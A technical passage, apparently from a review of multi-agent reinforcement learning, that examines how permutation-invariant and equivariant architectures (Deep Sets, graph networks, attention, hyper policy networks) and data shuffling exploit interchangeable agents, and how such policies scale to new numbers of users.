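They also prove a gain for a kernel method, assuming that rewards and transitions are smooth and that the designer knows the exact symmetry. They tested it on a small grid game, using the eight rotations and reflections of a square as the symmetries. The symmetric version had lower average regret over 20 runs, but in short runs the gap was not always as large as the theory predicts for long ones.

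*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of episodes in which the learner falls short of the best return by more than a set amount. Both bounds are proportional to the number of state–action pairs, so they shrink when the symmetry merges pairs. But the general formula doesn't fit permutations. It divides the number of states and the number of actions each by a single group size, whereas a state of the machines can appear as anything from 1 to 113,400 lists. Dividing states and actions separately also repeats the mistake of multiplying 1,001 by 11, and would put the saving at 908,000 instead of 108,000.

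The experiments used rotations. In one, an agent moved around a ring of N nodes, and the theory predicts an N-fold saving in training steps. With 5 nodes, the ordinary and symmetric learners needed about the same number of steps (281 and 290). The saving was 2.3-fold with 20 nodes and 4.6-fold with 35. With 40 nodes, the ordinary learner needed 177,334 steps and the symmetric one 2,157, an 82-fold saving and about twice the prediction. The ordinary network probably had trouble training at all at that size, which the count of redundant states doesn't capture.

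How much ignoring labels saves also depends on the order in which software lists the entities. Elesedy and Zaidi's proof assumes that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. If a program always sorts the ten machines by condition, an ordinary network receives only 1,001 different lists, so most of the redundancy is removed before training starts. Mazouz and colleagues tried this kind of preprocessing on a Rubik's cube by turning each position to a standard orientation. On the 5×5 cube, the ordinary network solved 43% of the puzzles, the same approach with standard orientations solved 84%, and a network with the symmetry built in solved 81%.

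### The permutation-invariant critic

The best-known early test with teams of agents is Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019), in *PIC*. They started from MADDPG, an algorithm with centralised training and decentralised execution. Its critic reads the agents in a fixed order, so they replaced it with a graph network, in which each layer computes new features for agent i as

hᵢ′ = ReLU(W_self hᵢ + (1/N) Σ_{j≠i} W_other hⱼ),

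where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The same two weight matrices serve every agent, so re-indexing the agents only reorders the features. The critic then takes the largest value of each feature across agents, which doesn't depend on their order, and turns the result into a single score.

The simulated agents trained for 60,000 episodes, with five runs per setting. In a third version, the ordinary critic received the agents in shuffled order. In cooperative navigation, the agents try to cover a set of landmarks, and rewards closer to zero are better.

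| Agents | Ordinary critic | Ordinary critic, shuffled training | Invariant critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |

The difference was not statistically significant with three agents (p = 0.19), which is unsurprising because there are only six orderings to learn. It was significant with six or more agents.

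Shuffling hardly helped, although the theory of data augmentation suggests that random orderings should be enough. That theory concerns how much information the data contain, not whether a given network can extract it in a given training time. Shuffling also makes the task harder for an ordinary network, which must fit many orderings with the same weights.

Two details make it hard to credit the whole gain to symmetry. With eight agents the two critics had similar numbers of weights (44,000 and 40,000), but with 100 agents the ordinary one had 413,000 and the invariant one 46,000, so the larger gains mix the effects of symmetry and network size. The study also tested a graph network that connected each agent only to its six nearest teammates, which is still permutation invariant. On a task where 15 predators chase prey, its best policy scored 3,163, less than the 4,416 of the ordinary critic,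 which had more information but was sensitive to the agents' order. The invariant critic that connected all the agents scored 10,239.

### Mean-field policy optimisation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a guarantee for very large teams. If agents are interchangeable, one agent's value depends on its own state and on what fraction of the others is in each state. In the limit of infinitely many agents, those fractions form a probability distribution, which gives what they call a mean-field Markov decision process. They justify this model with the count from the start of this section. For a fixed number of conditions, the number of unlabelled cases grows as a power of the number of agents, while the number of labelled cases grows exponentially.

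The MF-PPO algorithm alternates between improving a critic and improving a policy. Both networks apply one small network to each agent and average the results. The main theorem is that the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The theorem also requires the number of agents to grow roughly as K³, so halving the gap would take 64 times as many agents. More agents help because each one is another sample from the distribution that the network has to average over.

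The guarantee requires very wide networks and assumes that the critic's network can represent the value of every policy that might come up. It also doesn't cover order-sensitive algorithms, so the evidence for a saving over them comes from experiments. Li and colleagues gave all critics about the same number of weights, which removes the difference in size that complicates the 2019 results. In navigation tasks with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents, their critic learned faster or reached a higher reward than an ordinary one. This held both with one central policy network and with a policy network shared by all agents, so the gain didn't depend on sharing the policy's weights.

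Their critic also beat the graph network that Liu and colleagues used, in a three-agent test across a range of network sizes. Both are permutation invariant when every agent is connected to every other, so other features of critic design must account for some of the differences between critics in these studies.

### Separating symmetry from shared weights

Parameter sharing and permutation symmetry save different things, though they can look alike, and *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists policy sharing among the usual ways to exploit the symmetry. The table shows how many cases the decision rules have to cover in total if each of the ten machines decides for itself, using its own condition and those of the other nine.

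| | Others listed in order | Others counted by condition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each machine | 97,656,250 | 35,750 |
| One rule shared by all machines | 9,765,625 | 3,575 |

With ten machines, sharing one rule saves a factor of 10, because every machine's experience trains the same rule. Ignoring the order of the other nine saves a further factor of 2,732. With three machines, sharing saves more than ignoring order does, a factor of 3 compared with 1.7. Comparing separate ordinary networks with one shared symmetric network measures both effects at once, so in a small team most of the measured gain may come from sharing.

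A clean experiment would fill in all four cells of that table with networks of equal size and include a control like Adly's, with the same weight sharing but the wrong symmetry. None of the team experiments described here does all of this.

*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* compares methods for setting the transmit power of users who interfere with one another. With five users, a graph network that treats users symmetrically reached a total rate of 1.60 bits per channel use, against 1.35 for a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which scores every joint power setting separately. The graph network also shares weights across users and chooses each user's power separately, so the 0.25 gain has several possible causes. An order-sensitive network trained to predict only the immediate reward did better than both, at 2.02. Channels in this simulator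 change at random whatever the controller does, so predicting future rewards only adds noise. On this problem, the choice of learning method mattered more than symmetry. At ten users, the order-sensitive networks would need an output for each of about a million joint settings, so the researchers left them out.

### Dependence on labels in trained policies

In the same study, the DQN gave three users unequal average rates even though their channels were drawn from the same distribution. The user who lost out changed from one training run to the next. Nothing in the task favoured any user, so the preference must have come from the random starting weights and random exploration. On Jain's index, a measure of fairness that equals 1 when everyone gets the same rate, the DQN scored 0.74, compared with 0.91 for a fixed rule that gives all users equal power.

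Order-sensitive networks don't always end up this way. The network that predicted only the immediate reward scored 0.92 on the same index and had a much higher total rate. With a suitable training method, an ordinary network can learn from data to treat users nearly alike.

A more direct test is to shuffle a trained agent's inputs and measure the drop in its score, as Tang and Ha did with the cart and pole. Their later article on the same work, *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021), describes agents built to withstand shuffling. Each input goes to its own copy of one small network with a memory, and an attention mechanism (a weighted average whose weights depend on the inputs) combines the copies' outputs into a single summary for the policy. A simulated four-legged robot of this kind kept walking when the researchers shuffled its 28 inputs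 every 200 steps. A pole-balancing agent coped with 15 shuffled inputs, ten of which were pure noise. An agent for the video game Pong trained on a random 30% of the screen, cut into patches. It then played better without further training when it received more patches, and it won every game when it received all of them in shuffled order.

These agents solve a harder problem than ignoring labels, because they must infer what each input is from recent history. A policy for users on a cell tower doesn't need this ability, because each user's features are already named. Tests of such a policy should move each user's whole block of features together. Shuffling individual numbers would put one user's queue length where another's channel gain belongs, and even a perfectly equivariant policy would fail.

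The tester should also record the change in actions separately from the change in reward. Thakur and Singhal's reordering test counted changed actions, but a changed action doesn't lower the reward if the two choices were equally good, as when a policy switches on one of two identical transmitters instead of the other. A fall in reward shows that the dependence on labels does harm, but measuring how much training data a symmetric policy would have saved requires comparing learning curves.

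## Building a policy that ignores labels

A designer can make a policy ignore labels by shuffling an ordinary network's training data, by putting the entities in a standard order before the network reads them, or by choosing an architecture whose output can't depend on the order. The architectures described here all provide this guarantee, so the choice between them depends on how much computation each needs and which functions it can represent.

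### Shuffling, sorting and averaging over orders

Shuffling changes only the training data. For each recorded state s and joint action a, the program adds K re-indexed copies (σ·s, σ·a) with the same reward, and the network trains on all of them. Training takes up to K times as much computation, but running the policy takes no more than before. The network can still represent functions that depend on labels, so any symmetry it learns is approximate. The network also still has a fixed number of slots.

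Sorting makes the symmetry exact with an ordinary network g:

f(x) = g(sort(x)).

Sorting the entities takes about n log n comparisons and loses no information about them, because the sorted list still contains every entity. If each entity needs its own output, the program puts the outputs back in the original order at the end. If two entities have the same sorting key but differ in other features, the original list order decides which comes first, so the policy's output can depend on the labels again.

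Sorting can also make the input jump. Suppose the tower sorts users by gain, and two users have gains of 2.00 and 2.01 and queues of 0 and 50 packets. If the first gain rises to 2.02, the users swap places and the queue entries change from (0, 50) to (50, 0), although one gain has changed by only 0.02. The network has to learn to give each user nearly the same power on both sides of the jump.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *Addressing Permutation Challenges in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use attention as a learned form of sorting. At every step, one of their two versions puts the entities back in the order they had at the start of the episode. This handles reshuffling during an episode, but the policy still depends on the labels at the first step. That version did worse than the other, which rearranges the network's weights to match the current inputs.

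A designer can also average an order-sensitive network φ over every ordering:

f(x) = ρ((1/n!) Σ_σ φ(σ·x)),

where ρ is a second network. This can represent any invariant function, but it needs n! evaluations of φ. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, treat most set architectures as cheaper versions of this average. Sorting keeps one ordering and sampling keeps a few. The remaining option is to give φ only k entities at a time and average over all such groups, which costs about nᵏ evaluations. With k = 1 this is the Deep Sets architecture. Graph networks and attention, which compare entities in pairs, resemble k = 2.

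### A shared encoder and a sum

A Deep Set encodes each entity with the same network φ, adds up the results and passes the sum to ρ:

f(x) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

Addition ignores order, so f is invariant for any φ and ρ. Computing f takes n evaluations of φ and one of ρ. To give every entity its own output, ρ also takes that entity's features as input, yᵢ = ρ(xᵢ, Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)). The tower's rule has this form, with φ(g) = 1/g and ρ dividing 10 · (1/gᵢ) by the sum, so the pooled sum is a single number.

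The encoder φ has to be nonlinear. If φ only multiplies the features by a weight matrix W, then Σ xⱼW = (Σ xⱼ)W, so ρ receives only the sum of the raw features multiplied by W. Two entities with features 1 and 30 then give ρ the same input as two with features 15 and 16. If the task is to output the product of the features, the correct answers are 30 and 240, and no choice of ρ can output both. The encoder φ(x) = (x, x²) works because the product can be computed from the two sums it produces, using x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁² + x₂²))/2.

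Xu and colleagues build a central controller from equivariant layers of a similar kind:

yᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh(w(mean of all xⱼ)).

Here v and w are single-layer networks that all agents share, and tanh keeps the pooled term between −1 and 1. Reordering the agents doesn't change the mean and reorders the v terms to match, so the layer is equivariant, and so is any stack of such layers. The amount of computation grows in proportion to n. Each layer combines an agent's own features with the pooled ones only by adding them, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't approximate every equivariant function.

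The equivariant network scored higher than an ordinary central network with 4, 5 and 8 agents on a task in which agents that can't observe one another spread out over landmarks. With 4 agents it had slightly more weights (11,650 against 10,900), so its lead there didn't come from being smaller. With 8 agents it had fewer weights (13,190 against 23,720).

The researchers also replaced the decentralised policies of existing algorithms with this central one. In a hard warehouse task, one algorithm's best policy earned an average reward of 44.6 with the central network and 23.2 without it. Both versions shared weights across agents, so most of that gain probably comes from giving the policy every agent's observation.

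### How wide the sum must be

The sum reduces the whole set to a vector of fixed length L, which can lose information. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, studied sets of up to M entities with one number each. They proved that L = M is always enough to write a continuous invariant function as ρ(Σ φ(x)) with continuous φ and ρ, but that if L is smaller than M, some of these functions can't be written this way. Continuity matters because neural networks compute continuous functions.

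The proof uses the maximum. Suppose the pooled sum determines the largest element of any set. Two sets with the same sum then have the same largest element. Removing that element from both sets leaves their sums equal, so the next-largest elements also match, and repeating this shows that the sets are identical. The sum must therefore encode every element, and no continuous function can encode M independent numbers in fewer than M.

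A policy needs only a good approximation, and the maximum turns out to be easy to approximate. The 2021 paper gives a formula that pools a single number:

max(x) ≈ (1/a) · log(e^(ax₁) + … + e^(axₙ)).

The error is at most log(n)/a. For gains of 1, 2 and 4, the formula gives 4.17 with a = 1 and 4.00001 with a = 5. Other functions remain hard, such as the largest element minus the second largest, plus the third largest, and so on. If L is less than M, the worst-case error of any Deep Set on this function is no better than that of a constant guess. A network that sorts its inputs can compute the function easily.

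In the 2019 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues also trained Deep Sets to predict the median of a set. The error fell as L grew, then levelled off. The L at which it levelled off rose roughly in proportion to the set size M but stayed below M, probably because the networks learned to estimate the median of a familiar distribution instead of computing it exactly.

Entities usually have several features, and in that case the theory gives little help with choosing L. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that N⁴D² pooled numbers are always enough for N entities with D features each. For 20 users with 20 features each, that is 64 million, compared with 138 billion under an earlier bound for approximate representation. With 3 features each, the earlier bound is smaller, at 1,770 compared with 1.44 million. *Universal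 Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) reduces the requirement to the order of N × D if some continuous function of the features gives every entity in the set a different value.

These guarantees cover the hardest possible function, but a policy's target function may be much simpler, as the tower's is. A practical check is to double L and see whether the score improves.

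### Comparing entities in pairs

Some decisions depend on two entities together. Whether a blast is worth firing, for example, may depend on whether two enemies are standing close to each other. The encoder in a Deep Set handles each enemy alone, so ρ has to work out the pairs from the pooled vector. A graph network compares them directly:

hᵢ′ = ψ(hᵢ, Σ_{j∈N(i)} μ(hᵢ, hⱼ)).

For each neighbour j of entity i, the network μ computes a message from the features of both, and ψ updates entity i using the sum of these messages. The layer is equivariant as long as the links are re-indexed along with the entities. If every entity is linked to every other, a layer needs n(n − 1) messages, which is 90 for ten entities and 9,900 for a hundred. Linking each entity only to its k nearest neighbours reduces this to nk but may leave out an entity that matters.

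Self-attention also compares all pairs, and it learns how much weight to give each one. Every entity gets a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a linear function of its features, and

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

and d is the length of the query. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i. Without markers for identity or list position, the layer is exactly equivariant. Its n² comparisons make it expensive for large groups.

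*SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) reduces this computation for an agent that has to make only its own decision. Only the deciding agent issues a query, so the work grows in proportion to n. In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, a unit that can observe all 57, itself included, needs 57 comparisons instead of the 3,249 that full attention makes. However, the layer no longer compares two enemies with each other. Its output is a weighted sum of separately encoded entities, so it has the same difficulty with pairs as a Deep Set.

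Zhou and colleagues compared these architectures on a simulated robot arm that pushes cubes and flips switches. With a single cube or switch, the ordinary network did about as well as the others. With three cubes it failed to learn, while Deep Sets and self-attention did as well as a hand-built controller that finished one subtask at a time. When trained to imitate 5,000 demonstrations of the three-cube task, self-attention succeeded almost every time, while the ordinary network almost always failed.

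Deep Sets tended to learn fastest, but the tasks suited them because the simulator let cubes pass through one another and the policies rarely had to consider two cubes together. The graph network was the weakest of the symmetric designs and struggled on the task with one cube and one switch. This may be because a standard graph convolution averages over all linked entities with equal weights, so when all entities are linked, they leave the layer with the same features.

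### Moving and choosing a target: the hyper policy network

A StarCraft unit needs invariant values for its moves and equivariant values for its attacks on numbered enemies. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Multiagent State Space* (Hao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduces the hyper policy network (HPN), designed to produce both. HPN uses hypernetworks, which output the weights of other networks.

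If oⱼ is the row of features that the unit observes for entity j, the policy computes

z = Σⱼ oⱼ · hp_in(oⱼ),
h = B(z),
move values = C(h),
value of attacking enemy j = h · hp_out(oⱼ).

The hypernetwork hp_in turns each entity's features into a weight matrix for that entity, and hp_out generates output weights in the same way. B is the body of the network, and C is an ordinary output layer. Hao and colleagues change only the input layer and the layer for targeted actions, so B can be whatever an existing algorithm uses, including a recurrent network that carries information from earlier steps.

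Suppose a unit faces three enemies and observes only their health values, 2, 1 and 4. Let hp_in(x) = (1, x), so an enemy with health x contributes (x, x²) to the sum. Let B subtract 4 from the first number and 19 from the second, replacing negative results with zero. Let the value of retreating be (h₁ − h₂)/2, and let hp_out(x) = (1, −x), so attacking an enemy with health x has value h₁ − h₂x.

| | Original order | After re-indexing |
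|---|---|---|
| Health of enemies 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 4 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Contributions to the sum | (2, 4), (1, 1), (4, 16) | (4, 16), (2, 4), (1, 1) |
| z | (7, 21) | (7, 21) |
| h | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Value of retreating | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of attacking enemies 1, 2, 3 | −1, 1, −5 | −5, −1, 1 |

The unit attacks the weakest enemy both times, although its number has changed from 2 to 3.

The output layer has to read the enemies' features again because h is the same in both columns. An ordinary layer that computed three attack values from h alone would give −1, 1, −5 in both cases. After the re-indexing it would attack enemy 2, which now has health 2. The input layer removes the order, so later layers can't determine which enemy is in which slot unless they also receive the features.

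A tower can use the same construction to pick a user to serve, with one score per user. To divide a power budget P, the tower can give user i the share P · exp(scoreᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ). This rule is also equivariant. SPECTra scores targets by taking the dot product of each entity's encoded features with a vector computed from the unit's memory, without using a hypernetwork.

HPN's computation grows in proportion to the number of entities, but the computation per entity is high. With 10 features per entity and 64 hidden units, hp_in generates 640 weights for every entity at every step. The input layer is a Deep Set, because the term oⱼ · hp_in(oⱼ) depends only on entity j and is the same function for every entity, which makes it a φ. The width of the sum therefore limits what HPN can represent, as it does for any Deep Set.

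### What the comparisons measure

Hao and colleagues added HPN to QMIX, an algorithm in which each agent learns its own action values and a mixing network combines them into a team value during training. The combination won 100% of test battles on nearly all of the eight hard StarCraft maps tested, with five training runs per map. Network size doesn't explain the gain, since an ordinary QMIX network with more weights than HPN did worse than standard QMIX.

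Hao and colleagues also tested other symmetric designs on four of the maps. A transformer policy did better than ordinary QMIX but not as well as HPN. QMIX with either a Deep Set or a graph network did worse than ordinary QMIX. They conclude that encoding all entities with shared weights limits what a network can represent, citing the 2019 theorem of Wagstaff and colleagues. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it concerns the width of the sum and not the sharing of φ.

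A small experiment in the same paper points to another cause. Two entities each have a whole number from 1 to 30 as their only feature, and the networks learn to output the product of the two numbers.

| Network | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, shuffled data | 1,496 |
| Deep Set with one shared weight matrix | 1,401 |
| Network that picks each entity's matrix from a small set | 120 |
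| Self-attention | 49 |
| HPN | 6.3 |
| Separate matrix for each of the 30 values | 0.4 |

Their Deep Set encodes entities with a single weight matrix, so φ is linear and the network receives only the sum of the two numbers. Over the 900 possible pairs, the best guess from the sum alone has a mean squared error of 1,492, about what the Deep Set achieved. A second, nonlinear layer in φ would probably have removed most of that error.

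The Deep Set in the StarCraft tests had the same kind of encoder, and it also lacked an equivariant output layer. Its input layer was invariant, but it couldn't match attack values to enemies. When Hao and colleagues gave it HPN's output layer, it outperformed ordinary QMIX, though it still trailed HPN. These results are good evidence that the equivariant output layer helps, but only weak evidence against Deep Sets.

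Later papers report designs that beat HPN. Hazra and colleagues' design had the higher win rate in 68% of their test evaluations against baselines that included HPN. Park and colleagues report that theirs learned faster than HPN on a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark and on simulated football. Their argument that HPN's plain sum can't concentrate on the entities that matter is too strong, because hp_in can generate small weights for unimportant ones, though hp_in has to weight each entity without reference to the others.

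They also point out that QMIX's mixing network takes the agents as input in a fixed order, even when HPN supplies the agents' own networks. The mixing network is used only in training, so the finished policy still ignores labels, but the signal that trains it depends on them. SPECTra replaces the mixing network with an invariant one built from attention. In all these papers, the researchers ran the comparisons of their own method against others, and some changed several parts at once, so small differences in rank mean little.

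### Shuffled data or built-in symmetry

Hao and colleagues also argue against shuffling. In their product experiment, the ordinary network trained on shuffled data had the largest error, even though a network that reads both numbers separately can represent a product. On the StarCraft maps, they added shuffled copies to QMIX's training data and made extra updates with them. This helped on one map, but training broke down on the other three. The number of orderings can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling helped on a map where each unit observes 7 allies and 9 enemies (1.8 billion orderings) and failed on one with 4 allies and 6 enemies (17,280 orderings).

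Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MASkillBlender*, argue for shuffling. They train simulated humanoid robots to carry or push a box in pairs, or to walk to assigned places in a group of three. All the robots use one policy π, and each acts on its own observation, so the probability of a joint action is

π(a₁ | o₁) · π(a₂ | o₂) · … · π(a_N | o_N).

Re-indexing the robots reorders the factors but leaves the product unchanged. The training method updates the policy using a gradient with three parts: the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, the action's advantage (how much better it was than the policy's average), and the gradient of the log-probability. Hu and colleagues prove that re-indexing changes none of them. A shuffled copy therefore gives the same policy gradient as the original, which they use to justify adding such copies to the data.

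The theorem shows that shuffling doesn't harm the policy, but it also implies that the shuffled copies add nothing to the policy's gradient, because averaging identical gradients gives the same gradient. Any benefit has to come through the critic, which in their system is an ordinary network that takes the robots' data in a fixed order and does learn from other orderings.

Shuffling raised the robots' success rate from 6% to 100% in carrying the box, from 76% to 86% in pushing, and from 86% to 100% in walking. Each figure comes from 50 test episodes with the best policy from two training runs. Two robots have only two possible orderings and three have six, so the researchers could train on all of them. A permutation-invariant critic would give the same value to every ordering without any shuffled copies, but they didn't test one.

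The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the policy-gradient theorem covers policies that already ignore labels, whereas Hao and colleagues shuffled the inputs of networks that didn't. For an order-sensitive policy, a shuffled copy gives a different gradient and pairs a state with an action that the policy might rarely choose there. That is a problem for methods that assume the data come from the current policy.

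Built-in symmetry is therefore the better default for the policy. Shuffling suits parts that the designer can't easily replace, such as an existing critic, especially when the group is small.

Designers sometimes keep an order-sensitive network and penalise it for depending on order. Thakur and Singhal did this with their three-robot transformer, adding to the loss λ times the squared difference between f(x) and f(σ·x) put back in the original order. With λ = 0.01, the share of preferred actions that changed under random reordering fell from 50% to 20%, but the share of time steps at which all three robots preferred the same action rose from 19% to 74%. A network can satisfy the penalty by giving every robot the same output whatever it observes, and training had moved towards that solution.

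With four robots and the same λ, the collapse was complete, and every robot repeated the same action at every step. This policy still earned the best return of the six four-robot policies, −28, compared with −58 without the penalty. Each policy came from a single training run, and since the best one always repeated one action, none of them had learned to cover the landmarks well.

Without its markers for identity and list position, the transformer would be exactly equivariant. The penalty would then be zero from the start, so it would not push the robots towards identical actions during training.

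## Making the policy correct for a new number of devices

A symmetric network that accepts any number of entities can still perform poorly with a new number, because training at one size teaches it the right actions only for that size. The task's scaling law is how the right action for one entity changes with the number of entities n. The network also has a scaling law, which depends mainly on its aggregator and output layer.

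### The power example beyond three users

The tower divides 10 units of power in proportion to 1/gain. For three users, there are two ways to write this rule:

pₖ = 10 · (1/gₖ) / sum of all 1/gⱼ,
pₖ = (10/3) · (1/gₖ) / mean of all 1/gⱼ.

With three users the sum is three times the mean, so the two versions agree for every set of gains. A network trained and tested only on three users could learn either version, and its score wouldn't show which. The two versions differ when more users join.

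| Gains | Powers, mean version | Total | Powers, sum version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 5.71, 2.86, 1.43 | 10 | 5.71, 2.86, 1.43 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | 6.67, 3.33, 1.67, 1.67 | 13.3 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.25 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 5.71, 5.71, 2.86, 2.86, 1.43, 1.43 | 20 | 2.86, 2.86, 1.43, 1.43, 0.71, 0.71 | 10 |

Both versions are permutation equivariant at every size. The mean version spends 10n/3 units, because duplicating every user leaves the mean, and therefore each user's power, unchanged. It would be correct for a tower whose budget grew by 10/3 units with each new user.

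Replacing the mean aggregator with a sum doesn't guarantee the right answer either. If gains lie between 1 and 4, the sum of their reciprocals is between 0.75 and 3 for three users, and between 5 and 20 for twenty. The layers after the sum have to compute something like 1/sum, but they were trained only on sums up to 3. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its output continues in a straight line far outside the training range. If it matched 1/sum well up to 3 and then kept its last slope, its output would reach zero at a sum of 6, and no user would get any power.

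The reliable fix is to build the division into the output layer. The network gives each user a positive weight, and the layer multiplies the budget of 10 by that weight's share of the total. Wu and colleagues use a softmax output layer, which divides the budget in proportion to the exponential of each user's score. With a score of ln(1/gₖ) for user k, it reproduces the tower's rule for any number of users. They also point out that adding the same number to every score leaves the allocation unchanged, even if that number depends on n. The earlier layers can therefore shift the scores as n changes without harm, provided the shift is the same for every user.

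### When the scaling laws match

Wu and colleagues start from the Deep Sets form of an equivariant rule, which combines user k's own features xₖ with a pooled sum over the other users. If the users' features are independent draws from one distribution, the sum for a large group is close to n times an average. User k's correct output is then nearly a function f(xₖ, n), because the other users' details average out. The network's output is likewise nearly a function q(xₖ, n). Training at one size makes q match f at that n. The network generalises to other sizes if q also changes with n in the same way as f.

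They prove the case in which neither function changes with n and infer the general condition from it. Their averaging step is less rigorous than they present it. The sum's random variation grows as √n and becomes negligible only relative to the sum, so the argument holds only for a rule that responds to relative changes, as the tower's rule does.

Tasks have different scaling laws:

- **No change with n.** If each user has a separate frequency band and needs a fixed data rate, the cheapest power for a user depends only on that user's gain.
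- **Almost no change once n is large.** Wu and colleagues simulated links that interfere with one another, using 100,000 random networks at each size from 10 to 100 links. From about 50 links on, the probability that a link with a given gain should transmit at full power hardly changed.
- **A fall in proportion to 1/n.** A fixed power budget has this effect on each user's share.

In the interference task, the best power is nearly always zero or the maximum, so a neural network's output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why earlier neural networks with sum or maximum aggregators worked on much larger networks of devices than they had trained on, even though their internal values changed with the number of devices.

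### How the aggregators change as the set grows

The table shows how each aggregator handles readings drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. For attention, it gives the weight on one important entity whose score is 3 higher than every other entity's.

| Aggregator | 3 entities | 10 entities | 100 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 ± 0.58 | 0.5 ± 0.32 | 0.5 ± 0.10 |
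| Sum | 1.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Maximum | 1.35 | 2.04 | 3.01 |
| Attention weight on the important entity | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

As the number of devices n grows, the mean of their readings converges, with random variation that shrinks as 1/√n. The sum grows in proportion to n. The maximum grows slowly without limit if the readings are normally distributed, but if they have an upper bound, it approaches that bound.

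Attention is a weighted mean, so its output also stabilizes as the set grows, but each added entity dilutes the weight on the others. If one entity's score is Δ higher than the others', its weight is exp(Δ)/(exp(Δ) + n − 1). Keeping 90% of the weight on that entity requires a Δ of 2.9 with three entities and 6.8 with a hundred. A policy that learned to attend to one dangerous neighbour among three may therefore give the same neighbour little weight in a crowd.

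Adding n as an extra input gives the network enough information to compute the sum, which is n times the mean. But if n was 10 in every training example, the network has not learned how its output should change with n.

### Normalising fixes the total but not the split

Suppose the tower now wants the highest total data rate, with each user on a separate band. The best rule, called water-filling, gives user k the power μ − 1/gₖ, or nothing if that is negative, and sets μ so that the powers add up to 10. For gains of 1, 2 and 4, the powers are 2.92, 3.42 and 3.67. With ten users at each gain, μ falls to 0.875, so the users with gain 1 get no power and those with gains of 2 and 4 get 0.375 and 0.625 each.

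A network with a mean aggregator and a softmax output can't make this change without n as an input. The thirty users have the same mean features as the three, so their scores are the same, and the weak users still get 29% of the power. The total power is exactly 10, but the total rate is 24.2, about 7% below the best possible 26.1.

The designer can fix this by giving the network the budget per user, P/n, as an input. Given the gains, the best split depends on the number of users only through P/n. Three users sharing 1 unit get 0, 0.375 and 0.625, as do thirty users sharing 10 units. Training on three users with a range of budgets can therefore prepare the network for much larger groups, because the training will already have covered similar values of P/n.

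### The bandwidth experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a base station that has to deliver 20-byte packets within a millisecond and lose no more than one in 100,000. The station chooses each user's power and bandwidth to minimize total bandwidth. The users share a power budget, which a softmax output can divide among them. Bandwidth is harder to set. As the number of users grows, each gets less power and needs more bandwidth for the same reliability, and no formula gives the amount.

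They solved this by learning the scaling law separately. A small network learned to predict, from one user's channel and the number of users, how much bandwidth that user would need if all users had equal power. It needed 4,000 examples, 20 for each group size from 1 to 200. The main network, a symmetric one with a mean aggregator, trained only on groups of ten users. They multiplied its output by the small network's.

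They compared this design with the same symmetric network without the built-in scaling, and with an ordinary network that had 200 slots and filled the empty ones with zeros. The table gives bandwidth per user in MHz, calculated from their totals, and the share of users who met the reliability target.

| Users | Scaling built in, trained on 10 users | Symmetric, trained on 10 users | Symmetric, trained on 200 users | Padded, trained on 200 users |
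|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 (100%) | 0.17 (100%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.42 (100%) |
| 10 | 0.17 (100%) | 0.17 (100%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.38 (98%) |
| 50 | 0.21 (100%) | 0.17 (0%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.34 (91%) |
| 100 | 0.24 (100%) | 0.17 (0%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.31 (88%) |
| 200 | 0.27 (100%) | 0.17 (0%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.28 (100%) |

Both symmetric networks without built-in scaling gave each user the same bandwidth regardless of the number of users. The network trained on ten users met the target for no users at 50, 100 or 200. The network trained on 200 met the target at every size but used 59% more bandwidth than necessary with ten users.

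The underlying error is smaller than the zeros suggest. At 50 users the network was 18% short of bandwidth, and the target is so strict that small changes matter. When Wu and colleagues trained their own design without a safety margin, at most 57% of users met the target at any size. Training with a slightly stricter target raised this to 100% and required only 2.6% more bandwidth at 200 users.

The padded network did reasonably well at 200 users, the number it was trained on. It needed 100,000 training examples and nearly 14 hours, compared with 2,000 examples and 15 minutes for the main networks with built-in scaling. Its poor results on smaller groups are weak evidence about padding in general, because none of its training examples had empty slots.

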